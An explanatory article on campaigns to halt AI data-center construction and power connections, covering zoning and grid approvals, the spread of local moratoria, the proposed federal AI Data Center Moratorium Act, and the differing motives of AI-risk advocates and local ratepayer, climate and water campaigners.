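# Opposing Data-Center Power Buildout as a Way to Slow AI Development

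## How AI data centers get power and permission to build

Opposing data-center construction is one strategy for slowing AI development. Companies train and run the most capable AI models, called frontier AI, in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. These buildings need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. A government or a utility can withhold any of these, and the strategy is to persuade them to do so.

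Supporters of opposing data-center power buildout include AI-risk advocates, who campaign mainly because they think advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. Neighbors who attend the same zoning hearings have other concerns. *Moratorium Nation*, a 2026 survey of local construction pauses by the legal researcher Michael Bommarito, found that residents typically raise water supply, electric rates, noise, property values and the small number of permanent jobs. Both groups may want the same vote from the county board, but people disagree about whether that vote slows AI and whether groups with such different aims can work together for long. Most of these disputes are American and date from 2025 and 2026.

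### Compute, power and the gigawatt campus

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) describes data centers as the large facilities that hold the servers and storage behind the internet. For most of their history they hosted things like websites, email and company records, which are much less demanding than AI.

To train a model, a developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, and has it guess the next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of guesses, the software measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. A frontier model repeats this over trillions of words, then goes through further rounds in which it attempts problems and receives scores. One chip could not finish this in a human lifetime, so developers divide the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips exchange results constantly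 for weeks or months, which is a good reason to put them close together. Running the finished model takes far less computation per word, but the model repeats a long calculation for every word it writes, so the work continues as long as people use it.

Developers have found fairly reliably that more computing capacity, which the field calls compute, gives better models. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the capacity due in 2027 to bring smarter and cheaper AI and faster progress. They credit giant sites in Texas, Indiana and Georgia with producing recent frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the buildout and is plainly enthusiastic about it, but many people who want to stop the buildout would agree that more compute speeds up AI progress.

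Every operation on a chip uses a little electricity and turns it into heat, and pumps, fans and chillers use more electricity to carry the heat away. A top-end AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws very roughly two kilowatts most hours of the day. Half a million of them draw a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is about what 800,000 American homes use on average.

A gigawatt campus is a group of data-center buildings on one site with a combined power demand on the order of a gigawatt. Before the AI boom, a data center needed 10 to 25 MW, according to an analyst interviewed in Korolov (2026), *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*; some projects now reach 2 GW. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, should reach 5 GW and cost more than $50 billion, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. All US data centers together consumed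 about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to a Pew Research figure cited in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. A campus drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours, equal to about a twentieth of that total.

According to Bommarito, a large data center may cover 250,000 square feet and use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as a typical commercial building, with perhaps 50 to 150 permanent staff. Most zoning codes have no category for such a building, and this is the reason local governments most often give for pausing new data centers.

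### The approvals a project needs

Developers usually pursue land, power and environmental permits in parallel, since any one of them can take years.

**Land and zoning.** A city or county code lists what an owner may build in each district. Where the code allows data centers "by right", staff check the plans against the rules and elected officials don't vote. Elsewhere, the developer must ask for a rezoning, a special exception or a special use permit, and the board or council can say no. The developer then submits site plans, gets permits to clear the land and build, and finally needs a certificate of occupancy before anyone may use the building. A local pause can cover all of these steps. In 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped accepting or deciding applications for everything from rezonings to certificates of occupancy, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data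 Center Construction*, though it let existing data centers keep running.

States differ in how much of this power they give localities. Some let cities act unless state law forbids it ("home rule"), while others allow only what the state has expressly or implicitly granted. Bommarito found that Virginia and Pennsylvania do not permit local moratoria. In 2025, West Virginia passed a law that bars local governments from restricting data centers, an example of preemption, in which higher-level law displaces local law. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data-center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket pause, so it took the slower course of ending by-right approval, which means each new project needs its own vote. Urbano (2026) reported in *Data Centers* that neighboring Prince William County moved the same way in September 2026.

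**Grid interconnection.** Interconnection is the process by which a large user gets permission and equipment to connect to the grid. The utility studies whether its lines, substations and power supply can carry the load, then tells the developer what upgrades are needed and what they cost. A utility can halt projects at this stage, as AEP Ohio did when it took no new requests from very large users from 2023 until 2025. State utility commissions also have influence because they approve rates and special contracts. Michigan's commission has approved terms for one utility's customers above 100 MW that include 15-year contracts and a minimum bill of 80 percent of contracted demand. These terms are meant to protect other ratepayers from the cost if a data center leaves early or uses little power.

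Regional grid operators sit above the utilities, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sits above the operators. One operator, PJM, runs the high-voltage grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Who decides what at this level is still unsettled. In June 2026, FERC ordered the operators to fix their rules for large users, which was less than the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In October, it rejected most of a plan that would have let PJM cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation, partly on the grounds that the plan intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid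 operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Developers who cannot wait may generate electricity on site.

**Air and water permits.** Data centers keep rows of diesel generators for blackouts, and data centers that generate their own power may run gas turbines all day. Both pollute, so the operator needs an air permit, normally from a state agency that applies the federal Clean Air Act. For a large source of pollution, federal law requires the operator to get the permit before building that source. Bommarito estimates that a large facility uses 300,000 to 500,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, and that the biggest campuses use several million. The operator may need a state permit to withdraw the water or a local utility's agreement to supply it.

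**State approvals and tax breaks.** A legislature can pause construction across its state or bar towns from pausing it. It can also make data centers more expensive by ending tax breaks. Virginia exempts qualifying operators from sales tax on computer equipment and software, and a bill in its Senate would end that exemption at the start of 2027, eight years early, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Port Washington, Wisconsin, now requires voters' consent before future large projects get tax benefits. No project needs a tax break to be legal, so refusing one stops only projects that would be unprofitable without it. Unusually, ending a sales-tax exemption also affects data centers that are already open, because owners replace their chips every few years and would pay the tax each time.

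### When a refusal still bites

A vote against a data center is much more likely to stop it before the developer has applied for permits than once it is half built, because the doctrine of vested rights lets a developer who has gone far enough under the old rules finish under them. States set that point differently, according to Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a law firm's client alert. Some require only a complete application, some require an issued permit, and others require a permit plus substantial good-faith reliance on it, which in practice usually means money spent. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a current court case over this in Chatham County, North Carolina. A developer there says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after a county zoning permit confirmed that the code allowed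 it, and argues that the county's later moratorium cannot apply to the project.

Of the 348 local moratorium texts that Bommarito read, 77 percent contain no exemptions, even for projects that already have permits. A moratorium without exemptions looks stricter than one with them, but it is easier to attack in court.

Once construction is under way, opponents can do little more through zoning, and the power connection becomes the project's weak point, since a finished data center earns nothing without electricity. But the connection is also hard to block, because developers try to secure power contracts before they pour concrete, and utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory. In October 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) mapped 539 planned US data centers and 181 under construction. A new local moratorium affects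 almost only the planned ones, so any effect on the supply of compute comes a year or more later.

### Moratorium, ban, permit freeze, conditional approval

News reports use "moratorium" for several measures that work differently.

A moratorium in the strict sense is a temporary legal pause on approving or building a class of projects while the government studies them and writes rules. The median moratorium in Bommarito's survey lasts 365 days. The government must actually do the planning, since courts have struck down pauses during which it did none, and they grow suspicious of repeated renewals. This matters for anyone who hopes to use a moratorium against AI itself, because its legal justification is that it will end, usually with rules that allow some building. Mason, Michigan, for example, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had created a new zoning district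 for technology.

A ban has no end date, and a local government normally has to adopt it through the full process for changing its zoning code. Urbano reported that Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban on data centers in September 2026. A moratorium can also lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 5,000 square feet and later prohibited those above 12,500 square feet. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* presents Groton as an example for other towns.

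In a permit freeze, the executive branch stops issuing one kind of permit but leaves the other approval steps unchanged. New York's July 2026 freeze, which its governor presented as the first statewide moratorium, halts discretionary environmental permits for one year for data centers expected to draw more than 50 MW. Smaller projects can therefore go ahead, and so can large ones that already hold their environmental permits.

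A conditional approval allows a data center to be built on terms that may cover noise, water, local hiring or who pays for new power lines. Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* suggests that towns require closed-loop cooling and reserve the right to curtail a data center's power use in heat waves. After its moratorium, White County, Indiana, adopted limits on the hours for testing generators and a 20-year guarantee of nearby homeowners' property values. Terms like these can fully resolve a neighbor's complaint while still letting a data center run at full load. WilmerHale's lawyers, who advise developers, think the rules that result from a pause may affect a project more than the pause itself.

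### The spread of local moratoria

Local pauses were rare before 2025. Bommarito's April 2026 inventory lists 222 measures, of which about 207 cover data centers and the rest cover solar farms, batteries and similar projects. Of all the measures with a known date, about two dozen are from before 2025, 59 are from 2025, and 130 are from the first four months of 2026.

The early local moratoria were responses to particular proposals. Douglas County, Georgia, adopted a 90-day pause in March 2025, and other counties around Atlanta did the same that summer and fall as developers proposed campuses worth billions of dollars. In Michigan, moratoria began in November 2025 and spread to about 34 communities by April 2026. In December 2025, more than 230 organizations joined a campaign by the environmental group Food & Water Watch for a national moratorium, and a federal bill followed in March 2026.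 Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on April 14, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project, which the town of Jay had already approved on the site of a closed mill (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*).

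Davis and Olson, writing for Axios, charted a later version of Bommarito's data that shows 8 new moratoria in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, and they put the total by the end of October at more than 300. That total looks like a minimum, because adding June's 173 to April's 222 already gives nearly 400, although the April inventory included lapsed measures and proposals. Counts that use wider definitions are higher. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reports nearly 500 communities with a moratorium or a ban, and the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a Heatmap count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. All of these counts show the same trend, but none measures megawatts, so a township that no developer has approached adds as much to the total as a county considering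 a gigawatt campus.

Governments outside the United States have paused construction too. Singapore held back new data centers from 2019 until 2022, and Amsterdam stopped granting permits for a year starting in 2019. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data-center connections around Dublin in the early 2020s.

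## The case for halting construction to slow AI

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium on building data centers, mainly because of what AI might do to workers and democracy. He said in a video that a halt would "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to Wilkins in *Bernie Sanders Calls for Halt on Construction of New Data Centers*. In February 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a local moratorium, Sanders, in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs but added that the environment was not the only concern. When he introduced a bill in March, his concerns included "our very survival as human beings on this planet", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

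### Buildings as a chokepoint

Someone who fears AI might oppose data centers because they are much easier to keep track of than trained models. A data center takes years to plan and build, and the neighbors can see it. Axios reporters could map hundreds of them before they opened. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and outsiders can learn what it is capable of only by testing it, usually with the owner's help.

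Power is even harder to hide. A campus that draws a gigawatt needs either a utility's agreement and high-voltage lines or its own turbines and a gas pipeline, and both involve contracts and permits. A government that wanted to limit AI could start with electricity meters and building permits, without relying on what companies say about their own models. There are also few sites that matter most. The writer Andy Masley, who worries about AI risk but has doubts about this strategy, thinks frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses.

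Data centers therefore look like a chokepoint, a step that every frontier developer must go through and that someone else controls. Chips are another chokepoint, but a county board has no power over them.

Local governments have power over land use, and a zoning board can often vote within weeks, while a new AI safety law must first get through a legislature. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) lists the tools that local governments already have, from noise rules to outright rejection. The institute mostly studies the industry's power and its effects on workers and communities, not extinction risk. In Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000 people, more than a hundred residents spoke against a billion-dollar data center project at a planning commission meeting in September 2025 that ran past 2 a.m. The commission's meetings normally drew about three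 people, according to Understanding AI. The township adopted a six-month moratorium that November, and the developer later withdrew.

The public also largely opposes construction. In a Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their area, and more than half supported a national ban, according to *A nationwide movement against AI data centers is starting to win* in Better Future Media, a newsletter that backs the movement. An opinion piece in OtherWords cites an August 2026 survey in which three quarters of Americans opposed data centers, up from 42 percent a year earlier. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that data centers featured in 41 ballot measures in 10 states that November. It also cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who most favored faster construction were the most likely to lose their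 seats. That may partly reflect the swing against Republicans, whose president favors construction.

These figures measure opposition to data centers, not a wish to slow AI. Masley cites a Heatmap poll that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centers, and very few gave a reason related to AI safety. This may not matter to the strategy's supporters on the day of the vote, but it matters afterwards, when a company can satisfy opponents who were worried about their bills by offering to pay for its own power lines.

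The other main argument is that AI companies train new models faster than Congress writes laws, so even a lawmaker who is unsure about extinction might want a pause to study the question. A pause could also put pressure on companies that dislike regulation. They now get their way when Congress does nothing, but they would need Congress to act if construction could resume only after it passed an AI law. Understanding AI describes the national proposal as leverage of this kind, which advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights could all use. But the leverage works only if lawmakers hold out for a strong law, since a weak one would be the quickest way to restart construction.

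Opposition may also slow AI by raising its costs. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that canceled projects were "sapping confidence" among AI investors, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* (2026). Investors who expect some sites to fail will want a higher return from the rest, which makes every gigawatt a little more expensive.

Local votes can't stop a developer from going to the next county. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives this as a reason for a national pause, citing a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute adds that a data center in one town can raise bills across a utility's whole territory, so the town's vote does not protect everyone who pays.

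### What the AI Data Center Moratorium Act would do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. The bill would "slow down the development of AI", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Local governments usually justify moratoria by the need to write zoning rules, so this is an unusually direct statement of purpose.

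The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with findings, which explain why Congress is acting but create no legal duties. They are mostly statements by people who build AI or have grown rich from technology. Six of the ten warnings are about jobs. The plainest warning about extinction comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Only one of the ten is about a data center, Meta's huge campus in Louisiana, and none mentions household bills, water or climate.

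The bill's findings also list calls for regulation or a pause. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others later called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The sponsors also cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but both would support a slowdown only if other countries slowed down too. A construction halt in the United States does not meet that condition, so the sponsors try to meet it with the bill's limits on exports.

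The bill defines an AI data center by two alternative tests:

- Someone uses the facility to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill leaves undefined.
- The facility can draw more than 20 MW, and it has either server racks built to take at least 20 kilowatts each or liquid cooling that reaches the hardware.

An ordinary rack, or cabinet of servers, draws well under 20 kilowatts, while a rack of leading AI chips can draw more than 100. The second test therefore identifies buildings equipped for AI, whatever their owners plan to do with them, though it might also cover a supercomputer for weather forecasting. The 20 MW threshold is low. New York's freeze starts at 50 MW, and a gigawatt campus is fifty times the 20 MW threshold. Connected sites under common ownership count as one facility, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into smaller sites.

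The bill would ban starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center from the day it became law. Much of its force would come from stopping projects already under construction. State vested-rights rules often protect such projects from local moratoria, but those rules do not bind Congress. Owners could still sue for compensation.

The ban on upgrading might matter as much. New chips do more work than old ones with the same electricity. If "upgrading" includes swapping old chips for better ones, the bill would come close to freezing the country's AI compute. If it covers only changes like added floor space or a larger power supply, compute could keep growing inside existing buildings. The text is unclear on this, but its definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, which supports the broader reading.

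### The conditions for lifting the ban

The moratorium has no end date. It lasts until Congress passes one or more laws that meet every condition in the bill.

Under the first condition, the federal government would have to review and approve AI products before companies released them, much as it does with new drugs. It would check that each product works, is safe, and does not endanger working families' health, people's privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".

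The new laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI and robotics, through policies that prevent job losses from AI and spread the companies' wealth among the American people.

The rest apply to each data center that a company builds or upgrades after the pause:

- It does not raise consumers' electricity or other utility bills.
- It does not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
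- The communities it affects can approve or reject it.
- It receives no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation.
- It creates union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts that set working terms with unions before construction starts.

Finally, one of the laws must expressly end the moratorium.

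For someone who fears extinction, the condition on product approval matters most, but it requires approval only before release. A company could still train a dangerous model and use it privately, for instance to speed up its own research. The other conditions help that person by making the moratorium hard to lift. A new data center that burns gas worsens climate change at least slightly, so on a strict reading, construction could stay frozen long after Congress had dealt with AI safety. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, if the president signed the repeal.

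### Inspections and exports

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The reports would cover each facility's financing, water and energy use, greenhouse gases, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs, and agreements over land or utilities, and would include a certificate that the facility has used no subsidies. To check this information and enforce the pause, the department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines.

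An AI-risk advocate would probably want a different report, because the list leaves out how many chips a data center holds, how much computing it does and which models its operator trains there. Energy use roughly indicates the amount of computing, but a government that wanted to know who was training the next frontier model would have to ask for more information.

The export rules are much broader. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips and products containing them, including computers, networking equipment and data storage, if the buyer meant to use them in an AI data center or otherwise to train or deploy AI models at scale. The ban would apply to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium, and to any person in such a country. It would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

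Read literally, the ban on chip exports would cover nearly every country, including allies. To be exempt, a country would have to require approval of AI products before release, protect workers and limit the effects of data centers, and probably none would qualify on the first day. The sponsors say the ban would stop a global race to "build an AI that destroys the planet". It would make it harder for an American company to respond to a halt at home by shipping its chips to a site abroad, but it could not stop a country from making its own chips.

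The bill would let all operating data centers stay open, and companies could keep training models there and selling access to them. It does not limit the size of training runs or restrict research into better training methods, which let developers get more out of the chips they have. The bill would stop most growth in American compute, so the length of the delay depends on how much AI progress relies on new compute.

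### Where the bill stands in Congress

The Senate bill, S. 4214, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Sanders introduced it. It had no cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the House referred the bill to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs.

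Those sponsors stress different dangers. The summary in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate announcement had "the future of humanity", though Ocasio-Cortez still speaks of AI's "existential harm" to society in the same House announcement. The Office of Rep. Terri Sewell's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a response to the demand for water and other public resources.

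The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. Two weeks later, Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference at the Capitol where members and members-elect urged passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The speakers included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how most major bills reach the floor. Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the grid, pollution and health.

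Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium the week the House bill was introduced, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He is not on LegiScan's list of the bill's sponsors, so he may want different conditions for ending a moratorium.

Some Republicans are interested too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium in November and urged fellow Republicans to act before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Hawley has questioned experts about who is liable "when AI goes rogue", but in February he had cosponsored a bill that would let construction continue if data centers had their own power source. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia, a Democrat, wants a statewide moratorium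 that exempts projects that do not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals, so a company that met those terms could build as much compute as it liked.

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Both will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Opponents in the new Senate could require 60 votes. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto either bill, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. In the spring, before the elections, a forecaster told Understanding AI that the chance of passage was "less than zero".

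### What AI-risk advocates say about it

Sanders cites AI-risk advocates at length, but they were mostly not asking for a halt to data-center construction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, organized both the 2023 letter and the later statement against superintelligence. Both texts concern the development of AI systems, and neither calls for a halt to construction.

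Protesters have made similar demands. On March 21, 2026, four days before Sanders introduced the bill, about 200 people marched in San Francisco in a protest called Stop the AI Race. Understanding AI describes it as the largest AI-safety protest in American history. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, told the crowd, "it's not okay to pretend like this is normal". The protest called on each AI company to agree to pause if the others did. Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had chosen a demand that "we thought [AI company] leadership / employees could get behind".

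Trazzi had made a similar attempt in September 2025, spending two and a half weeks on hunger strike with another protester outside Google DeepMind's office to demand that Google agree to stop releasing models if everyone else stopped. Four months later, a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would back a pause that every company joined, and he answered, "I think so". The findings in Sanders's data-center bill appear to cite this remark.

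Trazzi and others at the march were pleased that "we have Bernie on our side". They were welcoming a famous ally who takes extinction seriously, which does not mean they endorsed blocking construction. PauseAI, StopAI and ControlAI all campaign against the development of more powerful AI, but that alone does not make them supporters of this strategy, since a group can share that aim and still think zoning fights are a poor way to pursue it.

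Working with the left has also caused friction. PauseAI organized a protest in Britain in February 2026 with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended and who thinks AI could destroy humanity, complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating" to some people on the labor left. In a North Carolina primary that March, a super PAC led by an AI-safety advocate backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

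A construction halt can only delay AI, because better methods will keep making existing chips more useful. An AI-risk advocate who thinks safety research is ten years behind might still welcome a two-year delay. The halt might also be a useful signal. If Congress stopped a major industry from building because of a danger to humanity, other governments would have reason to examine that danger more closely.

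Masley prefers to stay out of the strategy. Masley suspects that the backlash is "neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety", though is deeply uncertain, and refuses to repeat misleading claims about data centers to advance the strategy. But Masley also thinks that slowing AI much would take at least a national moratorium combined with strong export controls. The Sanders bill includes both, while the county and state measures passed so far include neither.

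## What ratepayer, climate and local campaigners want

Most people who campaign against data centers want lower electricity bills, cleaner air, secure water supplies, quiet, or a say in what a company builds near them. They are not trying to slow AI. Teirstein and Yoder count more than 800 groups in 49 states that oppose some 1,500 planned data centers in *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan*. They describe many separate fights over similar grievances, in which one person might turn up because of light pollution and another because of greenhouse gases or fear of AI.

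### Two letters to Congress

The closest thing these groups have to a common program is a pair of letters that Food & Water Watch organized. In Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), dated December 8, more than 230 groups list five harms:

- **Electricity use.** If the number of data centers triples in five years, they will use as much electricity as about 30 million households.
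- **Water use.** The same growth would require as much water as 18.5 million households use, just to cool the servers.
- **Climate change.** Fossil fuels supply 56 percent of data centers' electricity.
- **Electricity costs.** Rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, which the signers attribute largely to data centers.
- **Job losses.** AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The signers credit this forecast to "an AI executive", whom they do not name.

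More than 520 groups signed the second letter, which Food & Water Watch (2026) sent on June 11. Most of the wording is the same as in the first. The signers replaced the figure for electricity costs with the starker one that residential prices rose 31 percent from 2020 to 2025, after rising 4 percent in the previous five years. They also added a sixth harm, to Tribal nations, writing that data centers on Tribal land strain local resources and that generative AI often misrepresents Tribal languages and history.

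AI itself gets little space in either letter. Both have a sentence near the top about "lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration" and the item on jobs. Neither mentions extinction, loss of control over AI or dangerous models. The signers also blame cryptocurrency for the construction boom, which makes sense if the problem is demand for power but not if the problem is AI.

Both letters call for a moratorium until new regulations "fully protect our communities, our families, our environment and our health". Congress could meet nearly all of that demand and still let developers train any model they liked. But the Sanders bill would keep its moratorium in place until the government reviewed AI products before release.

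The signers changed more than the text did. In December they were mostly established environmental, climate and health groups, such as Greenpeace USA and Physicians for Social Responsibility, along with groups that had fought fracking and nuclear waste. By June, many groups that exist to fight data centers had joined. Indiana's list grew from two groups to 19, including No Data Centers Hobart Indiana and White County Indiana Against Data Centers.

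### The Stop Data Centers Coalition

On the day of the second letter, Food & Water Watch and its partners launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition, whose slogan is "No New Data Centers!" Its coordinating committee has eight members, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026). The members include Third Act, which organizes older Americans on climate and democracy, the racial-justice group MediaJustice, and Our Revolution, which grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. The coalition shares information and organizers among local campaigns. One committee member, Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition, has helped communities stop at least a dozen proposed data centers, and another member has helped pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina.

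The groups calling for a moratorium do not all want the same outcome. In Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Third Act's organizers ask for time "to get it right before irreparable harm is done", which implies that getting it right is possible. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch wants the public to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. An AI-risk advocate would find Wurth the more useful ally, because someone who doubts that the industry should exist may not accept any conditions.

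The organized groups have also been harder to satisfy than a typical ratepayer. In June, more than 200 of them urged Congress to reject a package that included a "Ratepayer Protection Act". An official quoted in Food & Water Watch's *200+ Groups to Congress* called the act a "false solution" that would do nothing about bills, water or pollution. In November, more than 160 groups wrote to Congress to oppose data centers on federal land. Gladstone's *160+ Groups to Congress* (2026), which reports on the letter, describes public land as the industry's way around local opposition. Two weeks later, 115 groups asked for a moratorium on such projects, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

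The coalition's reasons for supporting the Sanders bill differ from those in the bill's findings. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress* cites water, energy bills, the climate and "the fabric of our communities". Some of the bill's labor supporters come closer to the sponsors' reasoning. The AAUP, an association of university professors, endorsed the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of local communities and humanity", and objects to universities spending millions on AI with no clear educational use.

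### The separate complaints

**Household bills.** People far from a site may also object, because a data center can raise their bills. In Georgia, voters elect the five-member commission that regulates utilities. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won two seats in 2025, when data centers' effect on bills became a central issue, and took control of the commission in November 2026 for the first time since 1996. Dana Fisher, who directs a center on environment and community at American University, told Teirstein and Yoder that the Iran war had raised energy prices and made people more alert to anything else that might raise them.

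**Fossil generation.** Climate groups object to the gas and coal plants that supply data centers. Their interests can conflict with those of ratepayers, because a data center that burns gas on its own site may spare ratepayers the cost of new power lines but still adds to emissions.

**Water.** In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre data-center project because they fear for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. They also object to the project's tax breaks. Left-leaning Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers in June 2026 to protect its air, drinking water and public health.

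Complaints about noise and land come from people close to a site, who may be content if the developer builds elsewhere. They are effective opponents of that project, but campaigners who want to slow AI can't rely on their support beyond it.

**Tax breaks.** *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026) reports a poll in which two thirds of Oregon voters supported a temporary block on new AI data centers and nearly three quarters opposed tax breaks for them. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centers will cost almost $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters resented being told there was no money for schools while the state gave billions to data centers.

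**Local control.** Some campaigners mainly want their town to decide. AI Now Institute wants any federal moratorium to leave states and localities free to adopt stricter rules. But federal officials can also cite local control as a reason not to act. In June 2026, Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, declined to set national requirements for data centers on the grounds that local communities knew their own needs better, according to Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers*.

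**Dislike of AI companies.** Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that no one can name the head of Exxon Mobil, but the heads of technology companies are "real, actual villains to a lot of people". In one survey they cite, 7 percent of voters trusted technology executives to make decisions that affect their lives. This complaint is the closest to that of AI-risk advocates, but a person can despise Elon Musk and still dismiss fears of superintelligence.

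Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, found that Republican officials often object to tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats tend to object to environmental damage and resource use.

### What polls show about motives

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) describes the best-known poll, which Gallup conducted from March 2 to 18, 2026. Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, 23 percent were somewhat opposed, and 27 percent were in favor. A smaller share, 53 percent, opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

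In April, Gallup asked members of its survey panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with 18 percent mentioning water and 18 percent mentioning energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution. Most of the remaining responses were concerns about AI.

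Open questions may undercount AI as a secondary concern, because people tend to give the first reason that comes to mind. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* instead asked people to rate a list of possible influences, including AI development. A large majority of both supporters and opponents had considered five or more. Worry about AI may therefore be fairly common among opponents, even though few put it first.

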